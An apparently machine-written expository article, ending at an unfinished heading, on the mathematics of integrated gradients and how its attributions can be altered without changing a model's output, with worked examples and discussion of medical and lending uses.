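# When integrated gradients explanations can be changed without changing the model's output

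## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel of a photograph, an entry on a loan application) a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's share of the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first described the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), and the definition in general use comes from their *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Developers, doctors and lenders have since applied IG to models that process text, medical images and credit files.

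Under some conditions, a person can change the input so that the model returns the same score but the integrated gradients attributions are quite different. These conditions follow from the formula for integrated gradients.

### Scores, gradients and saturation

Here, a model is a function $F$ that takes a list of $n$ numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one number, the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ features, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier has one output per class, and an explanation concerns one class at a time, usually the one with the highest score. The network first computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Either the logit or the probability of the chosen class can serve as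 $F$. The attributions differ between them, so anyone presenting an explanation should specify which was used. The tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses a classifier with 1,001 logits and explains the softmax probability of one class.

The gradient of $F$ at $x$, written $\nabla F(x)$, is the list of its $n$ partial derivatives. The $i$-th entry, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ increases and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the list of coefficients $w_i$, which is the same at every input. Practitioners routinely inspect the products $w_i x_i$ to see what drove a prediction. This method extends naturally to a neural network if we multiply each feature by its partial derivative at the input.

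This often goes wrong because a network's score can flatten out, which is called saturation. Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the product of gradient and feature is also zero, even though increasing $x$, the only feature, raised the score from 0 to 1.

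Saturation is common in real networks. In a 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score that the image classifier Inception gave to its top class. The score levelled off for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits also levelled off, so softmax was not the only cause. For one photograph, which the network classed as a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938, most of the steepest gradients at the input were to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradients had been steep at pixels that the classification did not need.

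### The formula

IG replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input meant to contain no signal: typically a black image, or a vector of zeros for text, though other choices are possible. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. A point on this line has the form $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The attribution of feature $i$ is

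$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar G_i, \qquad \bar G_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The first factor, $x_i - x'_i$, is the displacement of feature $i$ from its baseline value. The second, $\bar G_i$, is the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature, averaged over the line. *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) writes all $n$ attributions as one vector, $\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \bar G$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

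In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the displacement is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the change in the score.

Integrated gradients is also easy to compute by hand for a function of two features, such as $F(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^2$ with the input $x = (1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$.

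1. The output is $F(1,1) = 4$, and the baseline's output is 0.
2. Both partial derivatives equal $2(x_1 + x_2)$.
3. The point on the line at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where both derivatives equal $4\alpha$.
4. The average of $4\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 2, so $\bar G = (2, 2)$.
5. Both displacements are 1, so $\mathrm{IG} = (2, 2)$.

The two attributions add up to the output, 4. Gradient times feature at the input gives $(4, 4)$, which adds up to twice the output.

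Both factors in the formula depend on the input $x$. Changing $x$ changes the displacement and the line from the baseline, and the model may have different gradients along the new line. The model's score at the new input can still be the same.

### The sum that software computes

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software evaluates the gradient at $M$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean:

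$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{M}(x - x')\Big).$$

Here $k$ counts the steps from the baseline to the input. In the example above, the derivative at step $k$ is $4k/M$, and the mean is $2 + 2/M$. Four steps therefore give attributions of 2.5 each, which add up to 5 instead of 4. Fifty steps give 2.04 each.

The size of the error depends on how fast the gradient changes along the path. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) states a standard result that the error in the total along a straight segment is at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2M$, where $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ is the length of the segment and $L$ bounds the gradient's rate of change along it. In the example, $L = 4$ and the squared length is 2, so the bound is $4/M$, which equals the actual error. Better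 summation rules converge faster. TensorFlow's tutorial averages neighbouring gradients (the trapezoidal rule), and Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation for a widely used PyTorch implementation, gives 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature as the default. Either rule would return exactly $(2, 2)$ here, because the gradient grows linearly along the path.

The number of steps needed varies a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear. For large language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports tests of nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at around 500, and the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

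The usual check is to compare the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$, which it should equal. Captum returns the difference as the "convergence delta". *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of this gap is exactly the numerical error in the summed integral. The check therefore covers only the total, and if one attribution is too high by 0.3 and another too low by 0.3, the gap is zero. A second useful test, included in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth system, is to compute the attributions with $M$ steps and again with $2M$, and measure how closely the two sets correlate. Too few steps can also produce a strange explanation, so both checks are worth running before concluding that an attack changed it.

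### Four properties

IG has four properties that limit what an attack can do. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) contains a short proof of each.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

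By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes at any point along the line is the sum over features of displacement times partial derivative. Integrating this rate from the baseline to the input gives the total change in $F$. Completeness also means that each attribution is in the same units as the score. An attribution of 0.3 means the feature accounts for a rise of 0.3 in the score relative to the baseline, and a negative attribution means it accounts for a fall. When the baseline's score is close to zero, as it is for a black image in most classifiers, the attributions add up to approximately the input's score.

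If $F$ does not vary with a feature anywhere, that feature gets an attribution of zero, because its partial derivative is zero at every point of the line. It is not enough for small changes to the feature to have no effect at the input. In the saturated example, small changes around $x = 2$ do not affect the output, but the feature still gets the full attribution of 1.

IG is also linear in $F$. The attributions for a weighted sum of two models, $aF + bG$, are the same weighted sum of the attributions for $F$ and $G$, because differentiation and integration are both linear. This applies to an average of several models' scores and to a difference between two logits. It does not carry over from logits to probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

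The last property is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. IG depends on the network only through the gradient of $F$, and the gradient depends only on the function, so rewiring a network without changing its function cannot change an IG explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score back through the network layer by layer, lack this property and can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs.

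These guarantees have a gap, because the integral requires $F$ to have partial derivatives at almost every point of the line, and a ReLU network has none at its kinks, where its gradient jumps. Usually the line crosses a kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for $F(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the whole line runs along the kink and IG does not exist. Software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the function is written. Under the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ yields $(0, 1)$, while the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ yields $(1, 0)$. Implementation invariance can therefore fail on a computer, though only for inputs whose line runs along a kink.

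Methods that average gradients along a curved path from the baseline to the input also have all four properties, but they can divide the output differently among the input features.

### Who relies on the attributions

Developers use IG to find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. They also applied IG to a model that classifies questions by answer type, and found that the name "charles" was a trigger for yes-or-no questions.

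*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that general practitioners at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain have used since July 2020 to screen photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. When the tool recommends a referral because of the disease, it computes IG with 20 steps, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws circles around them on the photograph. The circles usually mark signs such as haemorrhages. The study covers 22,962 patients screened with the tool. Three of the four practitioners changed their referral criteria under its influence, but the study measured the effect of the whole tool, not of the circles alone.

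Such aids can also mislead doctors. A review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, describes an experiment in which ophthalmologists graded retinas with the help of a model's predictions and IG heatmaps. Their accuracy rose overall but fell for patients without the disease. If someone altered a photograph so that the score stayed the same but the highlighted regions moved to healthy tissue, a doctor might overlook the lesion, or find nothing wrong in those regions and dismiss a correct referral. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) make the same point about tumours in *Robust Attribution Regularization*: when two images look identical to the eye, one would hope that similar regions account for the diagnosis in both.

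US law requires a creditor that turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that this holds whatever technology made the decision. IG is one candidate for producing the reasons, and *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) tried it on a neural network's lending decisions alongside two other attribution methods. The duty to give reasons exists partly to prevent discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a creditor whose explanations need not be faithful could disclose a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. If someone manipulated the attributions, an auditor who compared only the scores and decisions before and after would find no difference, and the rejected applicant might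 spend a year paying down a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

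## What it means to change an explanation and keep the output

Researchers who attack explanations usually start from an input $x$ and look for a nearby input $\tilde x$ with the same model output but a different explanation. Simpson and colleagues define such an attack by three conditions. Here $F$ is the network, $\phi$ is the explanation method, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to the input.

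1. The new input is close to the old one: $\lVert \tilde x - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
2. The output is the same: $F(\tilde x) = F(x)$.
3. The explanation is different: $\phi(F, \tilde x) \neq \phi(F, x)$.

An ordinary adversarial example is also a small change to an input, but it is meant to change the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write it as $F(\tilde x) \neq F(x)$, with no condition on the explanation. An ordinary adversarial example against the retinal screening tool in Navarre would change a referral to an all-clear, while an attack on the explanation would only move the circles on the photograph.

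A classifier can resist ordinary adversarial examples and still be vulnerable to attacks on its explanations. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes prediction robustness, where the label stays the same for every input within some distance, from attribution robustness, where the attributions stay similar over the same region. If the attacker only has to preserve the label, perfect prediction robustness doesn't prevent the attack, because every input within that distance keeps the label. In practice the two are related, and some training methods that stabilise predictions also stabilise attributions.

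### How strict each condition is

Closeness depends on how one measures distance. Simpson and colleagues (2024) used Euclidean length. *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) used the largest change to any single feature, and showed that its attacks can fit within any budget under any norm. The choice matters a lot for images. If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest single change is 0.03 but the Euclidean length is about 11.6, so a budget means little unless its norm is stated. Neither number measures what a person would notice. For sound, *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* replaces the norm with a model of hearing, and penalises changes loud enough for a listener to perceive.

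"Same output" has at least three meanings in this literature. The loosest is that the predicted label stays the same, which is all that *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) required. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still uses this condition, with a margin of zero, so the predicted class only has to stay ahead of the others. In a two-class problem, its probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.51. By completeness, the attributions of that probability would then add up to a smaller total, so part of the change in the explanation would reflect the drop in probability.

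Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter standard: the whole vector of class probabilities should stay approximately constant. Their attack searches for an input that minimises

$$\lVert \phi(\tilde x) - \phi^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert F(\tilde x) - F(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\phi^t$ is the explanation the attacker wants, $F$ is the vector of outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily a change in the output counts against a candidate. Nothing in this formula forces the output to stay exactly the same. In their main experiment, with 100 images for each explanation method, the label never changed and the median change in the output vector was about $10^{-3}$. That is small enough for most purposes, though a change of this size could still flip the label if two classes were almost tied.

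The strictest version requires exactly equal outputs, which Simpson and colleagues achieve by using inputs that produce the same output from the network's first layer. Their notation can mislead because they, like Baniecki and Biecek, also write $F(\tilde x) = F(x)$ for Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, which preserves only the label. Readers of papers on explanation attacks therefore need to check whether $F$ is a label or a score.

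Simpson and colleagues' third condition requires the explanation to be different. Read literally, it accepts any difference, however small, so even a linear model counts as vulnerable. Take $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, where the attributions are $(1,1)$. Moving the input to $(1.01, 0.99)$ leaves the output at 2 and changes the attributions to $(1.01, 0.99)$. This meets all three conditions with a budget of 0.01 per feature, but the new attributions correctly describe the new input. An attack is only interesting if the explanation changes by much more than the input does.

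Ghorbani and colleagues measure changes in relative importance. They take the absolute value of each attribution and divide by the total, so doubling every attribution does not count as a change. They compare the feature rankings before and after the attack, or count how many of the $k$ most important features are still among the top $k$. Their attacks aim to make the original top features less important, to move the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, or to concentrate importance in a region chosen in advance. Rankings can exaggerate a change when many features have nearly equal attributions. In the linear example, the two features start out tied, so the slightest movement puts one ahead of the other. Myana and colleagues instead use the angle between the two lists of attributions, which is less sensitive to near-ties.

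The most demanding goal is to match a target attribution across the whole input. Dombrowski and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog until its explanation looked like that of a cat, but even this is not a complete match, because their comparison takes absolute values and rescales each map to sum to one. The attributions $(3, -1)$ and $(3, 1)$ both become $(0.75, 0.25)$, even though the second feature lowered the score in the first case and raised it in the second, and the totals are 2 and 4. This may not matter for a heatmap that shows only which regions affected the score, but a rejected loan applicant would care very much about the sign.

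### Equal probabilities, different logits

Softmax creates a harder problem for the phrase "same output". Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier with logits $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and add the same function $s(x)$ to every one of them. The probabilities do not change at any input, because the extra factor cancels:

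$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + s(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + s(x)}} = \frac{e^{s(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{s(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

The gradient of each logit does change, by the gradient of $s$. Since IG is linear in the function it explains, the attributions shift in the same way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(f_i + s) = \mathrm{IG}(f_i) + \mathrm{IG}(s).$$

Suppose class A has the logit $2x_1 + x_2$ and class B has the logit $x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The logits are 3 and 1, so the probability of A is about 0.88. Only $x_1$ distinguishes the classes, and the attributions for A's logit are $(2, 1)$. Now add $s(x) = -2x_1 + 5x_2$ to both logits. A's logit becomes $6x_2$ and B's becomes $-2x_1 + 6x_2$. The class probabilities stay the same at every input, but the attributions for A's logit are now $(0, 6)$. The only feature that affects the classification now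 has an attribution of zero.

For a single input, a linear $s$ is enough to produce any target attribution, provided every feature differs from its baseline value. The attacker sets the coefficient of feature $i$ to the desired change in its attribution divided by the feature's difference from its baseline. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier, using gradient-based heatmaps. After the alteration, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

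The alteration leaves the probabilities the same but doubles the logit of A, the number being explained, from 3 to 6. If $F$ is that logit, the alteration fails the same-output condition. If $F$ is the probability, the alteration meets the condition, but by implementation invariance the explanation doesn't change either. The alteration therefore appears to change the explanation and keep the output only when someone holds the probabilities fixed but explains the logit.

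This mismatch is common. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that much of the work on heatmaps explains individual logits, and Ghorbani and colleagues explain logits too, but require only that the label stay the same. An attacker can also exploit the mismatch by changing only the input. In the original two-class example, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 3 adds 2 to both logits, so the probabilities stay the same while the attributions for A's logit go from $(2,1)$ to $(2,3)$. Two remedies are to explain the probability or to explain the difference between the two logits. The difference is $2x_1$ in both versions of the model, which gives the attributions $(2,0)$ at the original input.

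### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Dombrowski and colleagues write in their abstract that "explanations can be manipulated arbitrarily by applying visually hardly perceptible perturbations". This could mean that an attacker can reach any target attribution, or that there is no upper limit on the size of the change. The linear model $x_1 + x_2$ shows that these claims differ. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker who keeps the output at 2 can reach the attributions $(s, 2-s)$ for any number $s$. The change can therefore be arbitrarily large, but the attacker can never reach $(5, 5)$, because its entries don't sum to 2. Conversely, if heatmaps are rescaled to be non-negative and sum to one, the absolute differences between any two maps can never total more than 2, even if an attacker can produce every possible pattern.

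Dombrowski and colleagues mean that they can make an explanation match any target. Their evidence is experimental. In the main tests the targets were heatmaps of other, randomly selected photographs, and in one demonstration the target was a picture of a line of text. These experiments do not prove that every list of attributions can be produced. Dombrowski and colleagues also do not mean that the change is unlimited, since the same paper derives an upper bound on how far a normalised gradient can move in a smooth network.

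The claim of unlimited change appears in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods. Summarizing the attacks by Ghorbani and Dombrowski, Sarpong and Commey write that, for ReLU networks, a small perturbation can nearly preserve the prediction while changing the explanation by at least $C$, "where C can be made arbitrarily large". They say that they do not give a self-contained proof. They name the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from a network's convolutional layers. They do not name IG in this result, although both cited papers include attacks on it.

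For IG on a fixed ReLU network, the claim is false. Such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the partial derivative of a logit with respect to feature $i$ takes finitely many values. Let $K_i$ be the largest of them in absolute value. The average gradient along any line cannot exceed $K_i$, and the perturbation can increase the displacement by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\lvert \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) \rvert \le \big(2\lvert x_i - x'_i\rvert + \varepsilon\big) K_i .$$

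This bound may be very large, since deep networks can have steep gradients, but it is finite. To make $C$ arbitrarily large, one would have to choose the network as well as the perturbation.

Sarpong and Commey require the output score to change by at most $O(\varepsilon)$, meaning some constant times the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. This condition is weak because, in a ReLU network, every perturbation within the budget satisfies it for a large enough constant, including perturbations that flip the label. To be useful, the result would have to specify the constant.

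### What the attacker controls

IG depends on the input, the baseline, the path and the model, and an attacker might control any of them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) similarly classifies attackers by whether they can manipulate the input, the training data, the model or the system.

Most attacks on the input require access to the network, because the attacker needs gradients or weights to find a suitable perturbation. However, *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* presents an evolutionary search that steers an image towards a chosen explanation without gradients or other model internals. Such a search usually needs many queries, as *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* notes, so a service could make it harder by limiting queries.

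An outsider who submits a photograph or a loan application can normally change only the input. The organisation that produces the explanation has easier options, such as choosing a different baseline. A lender could pick a baseline that hides its real reasons without changing the applicant's score, because the model doesn't use the baseline to compute the score.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What happens to the output |
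|---|---|---|
| Input | Usually the network's weights or gradients; otherwise scores and explanations for many trial inputs | Stays the same only if the attacker finds a suitable input |
| Baseline | The settings of the explanation software | The input's score stays exactly the same; the baseline's score may change |
| Path | The code of the explanation method | Both scores stay exactly the same, but a curved path no longer gives IG |
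| Model | The training process, or permission to replace the weights | The attacker must preserve it on every input that someone might check |

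## What every attack leaves unchanged

Suppose an attacker changes an input from $x$ to $\tilde x$ without changing the score, and the model and the baseline stay the same. Completeness holds at both inputs. The attributions therefore add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ before the change and to $F(\tilde x) - F(x')$ after it. Subtracting the first total from the second gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big) = F(\tilde x) - F(x) = 0 .$$

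If one attribution rises, the others must fall by the same amount in total. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%, which leaves 57% for the individual atoms. To raise the bonded pairs' share of the same score to 80%, an attacker would have to lower the combined share of the other pairs and the atoms by 34 percentage points.

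If the attack changes the score slightly, the sum of the attributions changes by the same amount. The sum can also change if the baseline depends on the input. For example, one of the common baselines that Simpson and colleagues list is the point farthest from the input. If the software recomputes this baseline for $\tilde x$, the baseline's score may change, and the sum changes with it.

### Features that stay at zero

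As before, let $K_i$ be the largest absolute value of the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$. Then

$$\lvert \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) \rvert \le \lvert \tilde x_i - x'_i \rvert \, K_i .$$

The right-hand side is zero in two cases. In the first, the model ignores feature $i$, so $K_i = 0$ and the attribution is zero at every input. For example, if a lender's model does not use the applicant's postcode, no change to the application can give the postcode a nonzero attribution.

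The right-hand side is also zero if the feature equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions a model that identifies a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels get zero attribution even if they contribute to the recognition. An attacker can move such a pixel away from black, but a change of 0.03 gives it an attribution of at most $0.03\,K_i$.

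A feature's zero attribution can change if the model does use that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, where IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The attributions at $(1, 1.01)$ are also $(1, 0)$, but moving the input to $(1.01, 1)$ changes them to $(0, 1)$ while the output stays at 1. The model does use $x_2$, which got zero at the first two inputs only because $x_1$ was smaller all along the line from the baseline to the input.

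If $m$ features differ from the baseline and affect the model, the total and any $m - 1$ of their attributions determine the last one. When $m = 1$, the attacker cannot change any attribution unless another feature moves off its baseline value. In a 224 by 224 colour image in which no channel value matches the black baseline, up to 150,527 attributions are free to vary.

### Positive and negative attributions can cancel

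Completeness does not limit the size of any single attribution. Consider the model

$$F(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)\,x_3$$

with baseline $(0,0,0)$, where $c$ is a constant. At the input $(1, 1, 0)$ the score is 2 and the attributions are $(1, 1, 0)$, whatever the value of $c$. Now the attacker moves the input to $(0.9, 0.9, 0.2)$. The score is still exactly 2, because the last term vanishes whenever $x_1 = x_2$. The partial derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$, however, are now $1 + c\,x_3$ and $1 - c\,x_3$. Averaged over the line from the baseline, where $x_3$ grows from 0 to 0.2, they are $1 + 0.1c$ and $1 - 0.1c$. Multiplying by the displacements gives the new attributions:

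| $c$ | Attributions at $(0.9, 0.9, 0.2)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | 2 |
| 10 | (1.8, 0, 0.2) | 2 |
| 100 | (9.9, −8.1, 0.2) | 2 |
| 1,000 | (90.9, −89.1, 0.2) | 2 |

The third feature moved furthest, but its attribution rose only from 0 to 0.2. Most of the change is in the other two attributions, which we can make as large as we like by choosing a large enough $c$.

If the negative attributions add up to $-N$, the positive ones add up to the fixed total plus $N$. Completeness allows any value of $N$. A given ReLU network's steepest gradients limit $N$, but that limit may be far above the score. Someone who can also alter the model at points between the baseline and the input can produce any list of attributions that has the fixed total and gives zero to every feature whose input value equals its baseline value.

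If no attribution is negative, then $N = 0$ and no single attribution can exceed the total. In the table, no attribution is negative up to $c = 10$, where the first feature has 1.8 of the total of 2. Lundstrom and colleagues show that attributions cannot be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the input. Each partial derivative then has the same sign as the displacement, or is zero, so their product cannot be negative. A lender could build a credit model this way, so that a higher income never lowers the score.

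Such a model can still be vulnerable to attack. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ satisfies the condition, but changing each feature by 0.01 still moved the attribution for the whole output from one feature to the other. Most image classifiers do not satisfy the condition. In the retinal photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues show, the edges of the lesions have positive attributions and their interiors have negative ones.

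### Two ways to move an attribution

Each attribution is the product of a displacement and an average gradient, and a change to the input can affect both. Write the change as $\delta = \tilde x - x$, so that the new attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) = (x + \delta - x') \odot \bar G(x+\delta).$$

Replace $\bar G(x+\delta)$ with $\bar G(x)$ plus the difference between them, then subtract the original attributions, $(x - x') \odot \bar G(x)$. This leaves

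$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) = \underbrace{\delta \odot \bar G(x)}_{\text{changed displacement}} + \underbrace{(x+\delta-x') \odot \big(\bar G(x+\delta) - \bar G(x)\big)}_{\text{changed average gradient}} .$$

The identity is exact for changes of any size, provided both sets of attributions exist. Lundstrom and colleagues use the same split to bound how quickly the attributions can change in a model with a smooth gradient. One could also split the change with the new average gradient in the first term and the old displacement in the second. This moves $\delta \odot (\bar G(x+\delta) - \bar G(x))$ from the second term to the first, an amount that is small compared with the second term when $\delta$ is small compared with the displacement.

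In the three-feature example with $c = 100$, the change to the input is $\delta = (-0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$ and the original average gradient is $(1, 1, 1)$.

1. The changed displacement contributes $(-0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$.
2. The average gradient changes by $(10, -10, 0)$. Multiplying this by the new displacement, $(0.9, 0.9, 0.2)$, gives $(9, -9, 0)$.
3. Together they give $(8.9, -9.1, 0.2)$, which is exactly the difference between $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(9.9, -8.1, 0.2)$.

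The first term changes each attribution by the same percentage as the displacement. If a feature is 1 away from its baseline and the budget is 0.03, this term can change the attribution by at most 3%. Any larger change must come from the second term, which multiplies the change in the average gradient by the whole displacement. Attacks that exploit curvature or kinks work mainly through the second term. The exact attack that shifts the input in directions the first layer's weights map to zero works entirely through the first term. It can have a large effect if the budget allows a large shift.

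The two terms can also cancel. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, where the attributions at the input $(1,1)$ are $(½, ½)$. Moving the input to $(2, 0.5)$ keeps the output at 1. The changed displacement contributes $(0.5, -0.25)$ and the changed average gradient contributes $(-0.5, 0.25)$, so the attributions stay the same. IG gives each feature half of the output at every input to this model, so no attack that preserves the output can change the explanation.

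### Linear models

In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the average gradient never changes. The second term is therefore zero, and the change in each attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,\delta_i .$$

Ghorbani and colleagues note that a linear model's gradient does not depend on the input, and conclude that attacks on interpretations need some non-linearity. That conclusion holds for plain gradient heatmaps, but IG attributions can change even in a linear model. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ changes each attribution by only $w_i\delta_i$, and these changes must add up to zero if the output stays the same.

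If each feature $i$ can change by at most $\varepsilon$, its attribution can change by at most $\varepsilon\lvert w_i\rvert$. Two features can therefore swap ranks only if their attributions were within $\varepsilon(\lvert w_i\rvert + \lvert w_j\rvert)$ of each other. With a black baseline and a limit of 0.03, a pixel value of 0.9 can rise to 0.93, which increases its attribution by about 3%. A value of 0.01 can rise to 0.04, which quadruples its attribution, but the absolute increase is the same if the weights are equal. If a small perturbation rearranges the major attributions, the model's average gradient must have changed.

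### A completeness check does not detect manipulation

Comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores is a good way to find numerical errors, but it cannot detect a manipulated input. Both quantities are computed for the manipulated input $\tilde x$, and completeness guarantees that they agree at every input for which IG exists.

In the example with $c = 100$, the manipulated attributions are $9.9$, $-8.1$ and $0.2$. They add up to 2, which is the difference between the scores, so the check passes. The original input's attributions also add up to 2, so an auditor who has kept that input would have to compare the individual attributions to detect the manipulation.

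Large numerical errors also pass the check here because they cancel. With a single step, the software evaluates the gradient only at the input and returns $(18.9, -17.1, 0.2)$. The first two attributions are about twice their true size, but the sum is still exactly 2.

A manipulated input sometimes fails the check because the gradient varies more along the new line, so the sum needs more steps. Adding steps closes the gap, but the result is still the altered explanation, computed more accurately. The check is more useful against someone who edits the attributions directly, for instance by substituting another image's heatmap. The edited attributions will usually have the wrong total, although a forger who knows about the check can correct the total by adjusting one pixel's attribution.

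### When only the label stays the same

If an attack preserves only the predicted label, the sum of the attributions can change. The fixed zeros remain because they do not depend on the output.

Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, use completeness to express this weaker condition in terms of the attributions. The attributions for a class add up to its logit if the baseline's logit is zero. The label is therefore safe from the runner-up class as long as the attributions for the predicted class have the larger sum. For small perturbations, they approximate the attributions as linear in $\delta$, and the condition becomes

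$$M^\top \delta < b ,$$

where $b$ is the original gap between the two logits and the vector $M$ gives the rate at which a perturbation closes it.

Requiring the label to stay the same does not reduce the worst-case change in the attributions when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. In the linear approximation, reversing a perturbation reverses the change in the attributions but keeps its size, so if $\delta$ is the most damaging perturbation, $-\delta$ is equally damaging. If one of them narrows the gap between the logits, the other widens it, so the attacker can use one that preserves the label.

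Keeping the score exactly the same is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. To first order, the perturbation must then be perpendicular to the gradient of $F$. If neither $\delta$ nor $-\delta$ is, the attacker might have to use a less damaging direction. However, Wang and Kong's argument covers only the runner-up class. With several close competitors, $\delta$ might change the label to one class and $-\delta$ to another, so the label condition could protect the explanation too.

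### Heatmaps without signs

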